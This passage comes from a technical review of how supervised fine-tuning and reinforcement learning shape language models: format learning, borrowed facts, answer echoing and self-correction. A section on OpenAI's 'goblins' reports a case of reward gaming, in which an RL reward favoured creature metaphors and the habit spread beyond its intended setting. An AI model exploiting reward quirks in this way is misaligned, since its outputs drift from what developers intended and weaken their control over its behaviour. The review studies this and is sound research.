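If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. Such a law can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

To see what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the errors of Llama 3 8B and 70B. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew.

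They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the maths test, and the maths model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged their responses with LIMA's own evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time.

In a further experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B about 100 news events from after its pretraining. Each training example was a question about an event and its answer, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. Accuracy on these questions rose from 8% to 65%, or from 32% to 81% if the model had first been fine-tuned to reason in steps. Since the test used the same questions as the training, the model may have been reciting the answers. The researchers therefore also asked questions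 that required using the fact, such as who that artist's father is. Accuracy on these rose from 12% to 37%, or from 27% to 55% with the earlier reasoning training. SFT can therefore add usable facts, though the model used them much less reliably than it recalled them.

The reasoning results are easier to reconcile with the hypothesis. A few thousand maths problems are a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining, and training on them may have made the model apply existing skills more reliably instead of teaching it new ones. Raghavendra later summarised the work similarly, saying that a little SFT gives a model the multi-step style, though not always correct answers, and that more SFT helps but each further gain takes more data.

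Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the dispute persists because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They replace both with a measure of program length. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, for someone who already has a model with weights θ, is:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

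The program may contain compressed training examples, adapter weights or a prompt. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes many difficult tasks achievable with short programs. No one can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The researchers tested SmolLM3 and two Olmo 3 models on maths, translation and instruction following, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Reaching a pretrained model's best performance usually took programs of megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training, much shorter programs reached the same level.

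This puts the earlier evidence on a single scale, but it also changes the claim, because a short program does not have to be about form. At the 92 bits calculated earlier for the household response, 151 kilobytes could hold what a model had memorised of roughly 13,000 such responses. The hypothesis could therefore be true in this sense even if SFT taught a model thousands of individual facts.

### Learning the format from corrupted examples

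If examples mainly teach form, a model should still benefit from examples with the right form but wrong content. Since 2025, several groups have tested this on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces from another model and then repeated the training with damaged versions. These are the average scores on four maths benchmarks:

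| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving only the solution | 49.5% |

Wrong answers and random digits did little harm, up to a point, while shuffling or deleting steps removed the whole benefit. The researchers conclude that structure matters much more than content. But by structure they mean the logical order of an argument, which is very different from a stylistic habit such as opening with "Great question!"

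The collapse in performance when all digits were random also suggests that the model was learning content. With 70% of digits replaced, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the replacements), and each wrong digit only 7%. A model that can work out the correct digit and has learned these frequencies will still rank it first. With every digit replaced, all ten are equally likely, so the training data no longer favours the correct one. The small effect of moderate corruption is therefore compatible with a model that copies the frequencies in its data, which is the behaviour the loss favours.

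Consistent errors do more damage. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) changed one step in each of thousands of school maths solutions, for example by multiplying instead of dividing, and carried the error through to the end. They trained OLMo 2 1B on 361 versions of the dataset with different kinds and amounts of error. Average accuracy, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct, fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example contained an error. In the worst case, accuracy fell almost to zero. The model had learned faulty reasoning from its training examples, which is hard to describe as learning only form.

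The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence for the form view. When Misra and colleagues followed SFT with reinforcement learning on correct answers, accuracy returned to about 60% however corrupt the SFT data had been. They then replaced the SFT set with eight three-line examples containing false sums such as 655 + 115 = 26. After RL, this model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the model that started from clean solutions and 35.0% for one that had no SFT. The eight examples taught the model to write its working and answer in a fixed layout, and RL could then improve what it wrote there, but they can't have taught it any arithmetic.

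Models also learn to leave out a format that is missing from their training data. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on chemistry questions whose responses contained no reasoning, and the model stopped producing valid reasoning blocks altogether. With an empty reasoning block before each training answer, the model still produced valid reasoning in 71% of its responses.

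Other results of this kind have competing explanations. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found that small models often learned more from a larger model's traces with wrong final answers than from correct solutions written by people. They point out that many of the wrong traces contain valid steps. They also suspect that small models learn more easily from a similar model's text because it is closer to what they would write, and rewording the human solutions with a language model did improve results. But on a harder arithmetic puzzle, models trained on correct traces solved 34% to 38% of the problems, compared with 16% to 21% for those trained on wrong ones.

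*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model scored 50.0% on a maths competition after training on 1,000 unfiltered traces, but 43.3% after training on only the 421 with correct answers. The filtered set was less than half the size and had lost most of the long attempts at difficult problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the correctness of the traces matters.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to solve mazes using traces from a search algorithm. Models trained on traces from the wrong mazes did about as well as models trained on the correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. But these models started from random weights, so the mismatched traces can't have brought out knowledge from pretraining. Writing intermediate text seems to help even when the model learned from text that belonged to a different maze.

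### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Ghosh and colleagues compared what LoRA and full fine-tuning change, and their results support the form view for one method and contradict it for the other. They trained Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters (and, in a few experiments, 70 billion), Mistral 7B and the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5. Their five training sets were:

| Dataset | Examples | Contents |
|---|---|---|
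| LIMA | 1,000 | Forum answers and responses by researchers |
| Dolly | 15,000 | Responses by employees of the company Databricks |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | Model-generated general instructions |
| MedInstruct | 52,000 | Model-generated medical instructions |
| Tülu V2 mix | 326,000 | A mixture of open datasets |

Each model trained for three epochs, with a LoRA rank of 8. The researchers tested them on 800 general instructions and 216 medical ones.

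After LoRA fine-tuning, the model's predictions differed from the base model's mainly in the first 5% of each sentence. The shifted tokens were mostly openings and style words such as "However" and "typically". Training on 52,000 or 326,000 examples instead of 1,000 made almost no difference to the quality of the answers. After full fine-tuning, the shifts were larger, continued throughout each sentence and affected every kind of word. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless rated a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples as more factual and helpful than a fully fine-tuned model trained on 326,000.

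The researchers then looked for the source of the new words. In a fully fine-tuned Alpaca model, 81.2% of the words that began with a shifted token occurred in the training data. That figure means little without a baseline, because any set of 52,000 everyday examples would contain most common words.

Their study of false statements is more informative. Four experts marked phrases in the models' answers that were false or didn't help with the question, then searched the training data for related examples. They traced 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen phrases to such examples under full fine-tuning, but only 13.9% of 500 phrases under LoRA. These answers came from Llama 2 7B after full fine-tuning on Dolly:

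| Question | Answer | Related training example |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest breed of dog? | The Cheshire Cat | A list of famous cartoon cats |
| Who created Superman? | Jim Henson | Who created *Sesame Street* |
| When did Suetonius write *The Twelve Caesars*? | Around 100 B.C. | Julius Caesar's birth, around 100 B.C. |
| Why did humans evolve to believe in God? | To "create long distance trading outputs", among other reasons | Whether language is our greatest invention |

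The LoRA model answered the first three correctly. The fourth match is especially convincing because "trading outputs" is an odd phrase and the words after it also match the training example.

Other matches depend on the experts' judgement. The experts explained the Cheshire Cat by noting that both texts are about animals, but with 15,000 examples to search, a person can find a connection like that for almost any phrase. A string search found only about 72% of the marked phrases anywhere in the training data, so some of the links behind the 87% figure are probably based on looser similarities. The researchers say these causes are difficult to trace, both by hand and automatically.

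They also reworded questions to see whether the borrowing would stop. When reworded, the dog question still produced the Cheshire Cat twice. For Superman, they report that asking who was "credited" with the character produced a correct answer, but the answer they print is Chester Gould, who created Dick Tracy. Retraining the model without the cartoon-cat example would be a better test than tracing or rewording.

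The low figure for LoRA provides a rough control. If the experts could find a source for any phrase, they should have found one for far more than 13.9% of the LoRA model's phrases. But if they knew which model had written each phrase, their expectations could have widened the gap.

A separate problem is that the LoRA models in Ghosh and colleagues' study may have borrowed less partly because they had fitted the examples less closely. That study used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, whereas Li, Cao and colleagues used one ten times higher for LoRA. With those learning rates and a rank of 64, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, so it can teach more than sentence openings.

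### When copying a style produces errors

Style can also affect whether an answer is true. LIMA's responses average about 2,500 tokens, and Llama 2 7B wrote answers of about 1,160 tokens after full fine-tuning on them. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that these answers often began correctly and then continued with invented material, as if the model had learned to write long answers even when it lacked the facts to fill them. When asked what Kevlar is made of, the model described it as a synthetic fibre related to nylon, then listed uses such as sails, tents and rope over and over.

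The researchers had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA responses to what was factual and useful, which reduced their average length to about 520 tokens. A model trained on the shortened responses produced answers of about 540 tokens and gave para-aramid fibres as the source of Kevlar. Its answers scored higher for factuality and helpfulness but lower for depth, and four human experts also found fewer invented facts in them.

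Shorter answers contain fewer claims that could be wrong, which explains part of this improvement. The model that gave shorter answers also made serious errors, such as listing "black-legged kittens" among extinct bears. But the experiment shows that a developer can cause a model to make false statements by teaching it a style that requires more knowledge than it has.

### OpenAI's goblins

A habit of recent OpenAI models shows how a style can pass from one kind of training to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors.

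After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. Their use grew further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

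OpenAI traced the rise in mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without them. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

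Developers often reuse a model's own outputs as SFT examples, so outputs containing goblins could then enter the next SFT set and make the word more probable again. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and unusually many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

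The case fits the form view well, since a model can add a metaphor to an answer on any subject without changing the facts. It is weaker evidence about SFT in particular, because OpenAI's post reports no experiment that isolates the SFT step, such as training the same model with and without the creature examples. The habit had already spread beyond the Nerdy prompt during RL, so it might have persisted without SFT.

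### Why borrowed facts are hard to explain

The form view accounts well for the habits that users notice most. An opening such as "Great question!" suits almost any topic, so every example that contains it reinforces the same habit, and a few hundred examples may be enough for the model to learn it. The view also explains how a model can adopt the tone of its examples without reciting them, and why a prompt with three examples can sometimes replace fine-tuning.

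Facts borrowed from the fine-tuning data are much harder to explain under this view. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B could name the right dog breed, the Chihuahua, but after full fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset it named the Cheshire Cat instead. If the examples had taught only style, the model should still have named the Chihuahua, just in different wording.

A defender could reply that the words "almost entirely" in the hypothesis allow some exceptions, or that the model invents facts only because it is imitating an overly confident or detailed style. The second reply works for the rambling LIMA answers but not for "Superman was created by Jim Henson", which is short, plainly worded and about something the model knew. Ren and Sutherland's account, in which training on one answer raises the probability of its words after similar questions, fits this error better. It also doesn't require separating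 form from content, since the same update can make both "Great question!" and "Jim Henson" more probable, even though the opening suits thousands of other questions and the name is the correct answer to very few.

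## The view that fine-tuning teaches generation but not checking

A model fine-tuned on worked solutions often repeats its first answer after appearing to recheck it, even if the answer is wrong. This is called answer echoing. For example, a model asked for 23 × 47 might answer 1,071, write "let me recheck" and correctly work out that 23 × 40 is 920 and 23 × 7 is 161, but then give their sum as 1,071 instead of 1,081.

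The fourth explanation is that SFT trains a model to write solutions, including phrases that go with checking, such as "Let me recheck", but not to act on what a check finds. The model would then be reproducing those phrases the same way it reproduces "Great question!"

The training loss gives some reason to expect echoing. Suppose 90% of the rechecks in the training examples end with the original answer. A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones lowers its loss by repeating the right ones and changing the wrong ones. If it can't tell them apart, it does best by giving repetition a 90% probability every time, so under greedy decoding it always repeats the original answer.

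### How often rechecking changes an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured echoing in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Developers had trained some with RL and others with SFT on a stronger model's responses. Each model wrote 3,427 responses to problems from five maths benchmarks, and another language model marked every line that reached a possible final answer. Kang and colleagues call the text between successive answers a reflection. They count a reflection as confirmatory if both answers are right or if the model repeats a wrong answer, and as corrective if a right answer replaces a wrong one.

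More than 90% of reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure overstates how common echoing is, because many of the first answers were right and a good checker would repeat those too. A model that solves 85% of problems on the first attempt has at most 15% left to correct. A better measure is the wrong-to-right rate, the chance that the next answer is right when the current one is wrong.

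Neither measure covers checks that a model makes before it reaches its first answer. *FoE* (2026) reports that within the first solution, 67.1% of reasoning models' responses to their own errors were true corrections and 32.4% were fake ones. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct became more common than true corrections. A model may therefore check its intermediate steps fairly well and still repeat its final answer. Kang and colleagues count the benefit of those earlier checks as a better first answer.

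### Training on corrections

To test whether SFT can teach correction, Kang and colleagues collected two responses from Qwen3-8B to each of about 6,000 maths problems. In one, the model had corrected a wrong answer at least once. In the other, it had only confirmed right answers. They then built five training sets from the same problems, with different shares of corrective responses, and fine-tuned two models on each:

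| Corrective responses in training | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong-to-right rate | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong-to-right rate | Qwen2.5 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

The wrong-to-right rate stayed near 4% to 6% whatever the models trained on. Training on examples of successful correction helped no more than training on examples with nothing to correct.

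In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the number of reflections by cutting off training responses after a set number of answers, from one to six. They kept every training set at 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest responses had about half as many problems as the set with the shortest (3,405 against 6,754). Models trained on the longest responses still scored 4.05 points higher on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that a response with many reflections shows several ways of solving the same problem, which helps a model solve new problems at the first attempt.

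The wrong-to-right rate can still underestimate checking. A model might detect that its answer is wrong but fail to find the right one, especially on a competition problem that was too hard for it the first time. It would then get the same score as a model that detected no error.

### Sampling an answer and deciding whether to keep it

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates generation from checking. It treats a response as a series of rounds. In each round, the model samples an answer and its working, then decides whether to keep the answer or try again. One network does both, so the split is only a way of analysing what training changes.

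The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts:

log p(response) = Σ log p(working and answer) + Σ log p(decision)

The first sum has a term for every token of every attempt. If a response contains two 300-token attempts and each decision takes one token, the SFT loss has 600 terms for writing answers and two for deciding whether to keep them. A model can therefore remove most of its loss by writing more like the examples, even if it learns almost nothing about when to reject an answer.

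RL instead scores the whole response. Zhao and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to the same problem and each receives an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight responses are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The right ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The update multiplies the gradient of every part of a response by that response's advantage. If the model rejected a wrong answer and then found the right one, the decision to reject gets a weight of 1.73, the same as each token of the final answer. If it kept a wrong answer, that decision gets −0.58. Zhao and colleagues argue that this equal weighting is why RL teaches a model to check its answers and SFT does not.

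They also derive a formula for the accuracy of the final answer. Let s be the chance that an attempt is right, c the chance that the model keeps a right answer, and w the chance that it rejects a wrong one:

accuracy = s·c / (1 − [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)w])

The numerator is the chance that a round ends with the model keeping a right answer, and the square brackets contain the chance that it tries again. The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and that there is no limit on the number of attempts.

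If half of all attempts are right and the model always keeps right answers, then s = 0.5 and c = 1. If the model rejects half of the wrong answers, its accuracy rises to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. If it rejects none, accuracy stays at 0.5. Accuracy also stays at 0.5 if the model rejects half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so retrying helps only if it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones.

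*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning. With unlimited attempts, retrying rejected steps improves accuracy as long as the rates of accepting wrong steps and rejecting right ones add up to less than one. Even a weak check is therefore useful if it does better than chance.

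### The multiplication experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested their account on long multiplication. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 problems that multiply a four-digit number by a five-digit one. One SFT set contained direct solutions. Another contained solutions that could include failed attempts, detected errors and corrections. A third version of the model trained with RL. The test problems multiplied a three-digit number by one of three to nine digits, with 100 problems of each size. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

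| Training | 3×3 | 3×4 | 3×5 | 3×6 | 3×7 | 3×8 | 3×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 34 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SFT on direct solutions | 75 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT with corrections | 96 | 92 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 53 | 34 |

SFT with corrections did as well as RL up to 3×5, then fell far behind. With 100 problems per size, the small differences on the easier sizes mean little. The gap at 3×6 is too large to come from the choice of test problems, since the 95% confidence intervals are 39% to 59% for SFT and 84% to 96% for RL. These intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

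The researchers then estimated s, c and w from the models' responses. Both models kept nearly all their right answers. The RL model rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers at every problem size, even though its first-try accuracy fell from about 80% on the easiest problems to below 20% on the hardest. The SFT model's rejection rate fell towards zero on the harder problems, so it mostly repeated its first answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that RL generalised better primarily because it improved the model's decisions.

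Their formula suggests that first answers mattered more. If the SFT model kept nearly all its wrong answers at 3×6, its first-try accuracy was also about 49%. Rejecting half of its wrong answers would have raised its score to 66%, still far below 90%. We can also estimate how the RL model would have done without checking. Taking 50% as its rejection rate, the formula gives these first-try accuracies:

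| Problem size | SFT with corrections | RL, first try (estimated) | RL, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×6 | 49% | 82% | 90% |
| 3×7 | 4% | 56% | 72% |
| 3×9 | 0% | 20% | 34% |

By these estimates, checking accounted for 8 to 16 points of the RL model's lead, and better first attempts accounted for the rest. Zhao and colleagues report that first-try accuracy fell faster under SFT, but they give this less weight than it has in these estimates.

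One problem with the estimates of s, c and w is that they leave out responses longer than 8,192 tokens, and a response in which the model keeps rejecting its answers is more likely to reach that length. The close match between predicted and observed accuracy also gives little support to the two-stage account, although the researchers present it as support. The predictions use rates measured in the same models' responses, so a close match shows little more than that the formula adds up the rates correctly.

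### Whether the loss neglects decisions

The mathematical argument is weaker than the experiment. Zhao and colleagues' main proof is about the KL penalty, which many RL recipes use to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, and they then treat SFT as resembling this penalty. But SFT moves a model towards the examples, including any good decisions they contain, instead of limiting how far it changes. The penalty also has a term for every token, so changing a long answer adds a larger penalty than changing a short decision. That leaves decisions freer to change than answers, which should make checking easier to learn.

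The number of terms doesn't distinguish SFT from RL either, because a 300-token attempt contributes 300 terms in both. SFT gives the gradient of each token's log-probability a weight of one, and RL gives each a weight of A. An appendix makes a separate argument from the implicit reward that Wu and colleagues derived, but it starts from the same equal weights.

A more convincing difference is that A can be negative, so when the model keeps a wrong answer, RL makes that decision less probable. SFT has no examples of bad decisions to discourage, and it trains the model on decisions about answers it didn't write.

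The definition of a decision also changes between the proof and the experiment. In the proof, a decision is a single token. In the experiment, the researchers searched for set phrases such as "Let me recompute" and "I made a mistake", and counted the text from each phrase to the next answer, which can be as long as an attempt, as part of the decision. A model that reconsidered its answer using other phrases would count as having kept it.

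Other studies also cast doubt on whether rewarding right answers is enough to teach checking. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after RL. In the 7-billion-parameter model, better first answers added 7.7 points and reflections added 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. The models were solving competition problems, where a second attempt may be less likely to succeed than in multiplication.

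d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million responses that Qwen2.5 and Llama models wrote at different stages of RL. The models changed their approach partway through in only about 6.3% of responses. These changes did not become more common as training went on, and they usually went with lower accuracy. That could be partly because models change course more often on problems they find hard.

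Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested checking more directly. They used RL to train some models to solve maths problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. They then asked every model to judge solutions by a different model. These are the shares of correct judgements:

| Model | Before RL | After RL on solving | After RL on judging |
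|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on solving problems clearly improved judgement only in the largest model, and worsened it in the 3-billion-parameter one. Training on judging improved judgement in all three models and taught them to solve problems about as well as training on solving did. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.9% after training on solving and 38.4% after training on judging, with about a quarter as many tokens in the second case. So what the reward measures seems to matter as much as the use of RL.

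### Learning from another model's mistakes

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason why SFT fails to teach correction. The training examples contain the mistakes of whichever model generated those examples, and the fine-tuned model makes different mistakes.

They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt maths problems twice, with an instruction in between to fix any error in the first solution. From its responses they built several SFT sets. Some contained only successful corrections, while others paired a wrong solution with a right one to the same problem. Versions of both sets also included pairs in which both solutions were right. The last row of the table shows SCoRe, the RL method they developed. The last two columns are shares of all problems:

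| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SFT on wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
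| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

When every training example contained a successful correction, the model also changed many right answers. Adding examples in which both attempts were right mostly stopped this, but in one case the model no longer corrected any wrong answers on its second attempt. SFT seems to have taught the model how often to change an answer but not which answers to change.

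The researchers also measured the edit distance between the two attempts, divided by their combined length. The fine-tuned models often made no edits, whereas the original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution. Edit distance detects echoing in the wording as well as in the final answer, though a low value is not a problem when the first attempt was right.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the source of the mistakes mattered by giving the model trained on paired solutions two sets of first attempts to correct. As training went on, it became better at correcting a fixed set from the original model and worse at correcting its own. In a similar programming test, a model trained with SFT on paired programs repaired faulty programs by PaLM 2, an older Google model, almost as well as a model trained with SCoRe (59.8% against 60.6%). But when the models revised their own programs,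 the SFT model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the SCoRe model's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. The SFT model's skill at repairing programs did not carry over to its own mistakes. This resembles exposure bias, since in both cases the model has to continue from text unlike its training text.

Training on the model's own mistakes was not enough to teach checking either. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary RL to reward the second attempt, both attempts improved together and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it. If RL taught checking just by giving every part of a response the same weight, as Zhao and colleagues propose, this training should have taught the model to check its answers.

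SCoRe avoids the problem in two stages. The first rewards the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's, so the model can't earn the reward just by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus:

bonus = α × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

With α above 1, the model gets a much larger reward for correcting a wrong answer than for repeating a right one, and a larger penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Without the bonus, the improvement from first to second attempt fell from 4.4 points to 2.6. Even with SCoRe, the model corrected only about one in seven of its wrong answers.

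### When fine-tuning does teach checking

Other experiments show that SFT can teach some checking. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but left the same statement alone when it appeared in its own reply. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

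blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. These models usually had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it on their own text. Tsui attributes this to the SFT data. In several common SFT sets, including the one for OLMo 2, the median example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning traces, the median example contains 170.

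Tsui then used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and the blind spot shrank by 76% on average. On school maths problems it fell from 97% to 35%, although over 98% of the traces weren't about maths. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that SFT can't teach checking. But adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot across the 14 models by 89%. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the model use an ability it already had.

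That could also explain an earlier negative result. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models learned to correct errors in school maths when their pretraining data contained mistakes followed by corrections, but not when such data appeared only in LoRA fine-tuning. Llama 3.1's pretraining data probably contained many corrections, so Tsui's model may have needed only a cue to correct errors.

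Inserted errors are also easier to catch than a model's own. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model may lack the knowledge to recognise or fix the rest, in which case checking more often would not help.

SFT can also train the decision itself. Yu and colleagues trained very small transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to predict whether the steps they generated in multiplication and Sudoku problems were right. The labels came from an expert checker, such as a rule-based program. Learning to check also helped the models learn to solve the problems. Later RL made them reflect more often but did not reliably reduce their checking errors, which is nearly the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues' account predicts. These models had no natural language or general knowledge, so large models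 may behave differently. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trained larger models with SFT on their own critiques, filtered with the help of known answers, and then with RL that rewarded good reflection. Accuracy and self-correction both improved, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained little from the SFT stage.

Recent agents check their work with some success. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten of them on command-line tasks. On average, they detected 61% of their wrong solutions and accepted 90% of their correct ones, and their final solutions were correct 25 percentage points more often than their first ones. An agent at a command line can run a program and see whether it fails, which relies less on the model's own judgement than rechecking a sum does.

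### Whether a check would catch borrowed text

None of these experiments tested whether a model can catch text it has borrowed from a training example. A missing check can explain why the household-tips model doesn't remove salt from an answer about candle wax, but not why it wrote about salt in the first place. Something else has to make "salt" probable there, such as Ren and Sutherland's similarity effect. A missing check explains even less about style, because "Great question!" is not an error, and a model that checked its answers perfectly could leave it in.

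The view is more useful for borrowed facts. After full fine-tuning in Ghosh and colleagues' study, Llama 2 7B named the Cheshire Cat as the smallest breed of dog. Tsui's method could show whether a check would have helped. A researcher would put the same answer in a user's message and ask the fine-tuned model whether it is right. If the model replied that the smallest breed is the Chihuahua, it would still have the knowledge but have failed to apply it to its own answer. If it accepted the Cheshire Cat, fine-tuning would probably have damaged the knowledge or made it harder to reach, and asking the model to recheck would do little good.

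## Whether the cause lies in the training method or in the data

Many researchers think SFT makes models memorise by its nature, while RL teaches them rules that carry over to new problems. Others think the usual comparisons used poorer data for SFT than for RL. If the method is the cause, every model trained with SFT should memorise to some degree, whereas developers can fix a data problem by writing different examples.

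The case against SFT rests largely on *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). A footnote in the paper defines memorisation as the capacity to generate near-exact copies of training examples, but the experiments test whether a model can still do a task after one of the task's rules changes. A model that fails this test may have kept a habit from its training data without repeating any of the text.

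### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. During training, the prompt says jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, the prompt says they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these cards.

In the navigation task, the model follows directions such as "turn left to face east" through city streets, choosing one action at a time. During training it has to name turns by compass direction, but in the test it has to name them as left or right. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

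Chu and colleagues first gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some SFT so that it would answer in the required format. From that checkpoint they trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using equal amounts of computation. These are the results under the changed rules, as the share of card hands solved or of navigation steps taken correctly:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
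|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse on all four tests and RL made it better, although the model still failed most of the card hands after RL.

### What a model fitted to one rule does

Suppose the hand is an ace, a 3, a king and a 6. Under the training rule the king counts as 10, so one solution is 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24. Under the changed rule it counts as 13, so one solution is (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24. A model that has learned to treat every king as 10 will give the first formula in both games and score nothing in the second, even though its arithmetic is correct.

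The navigation test is even simpler, because the instruction "turn left to face east" contains the right answer under both rules. The trained model has learned to pick out "east", which is no longer an allowed action.

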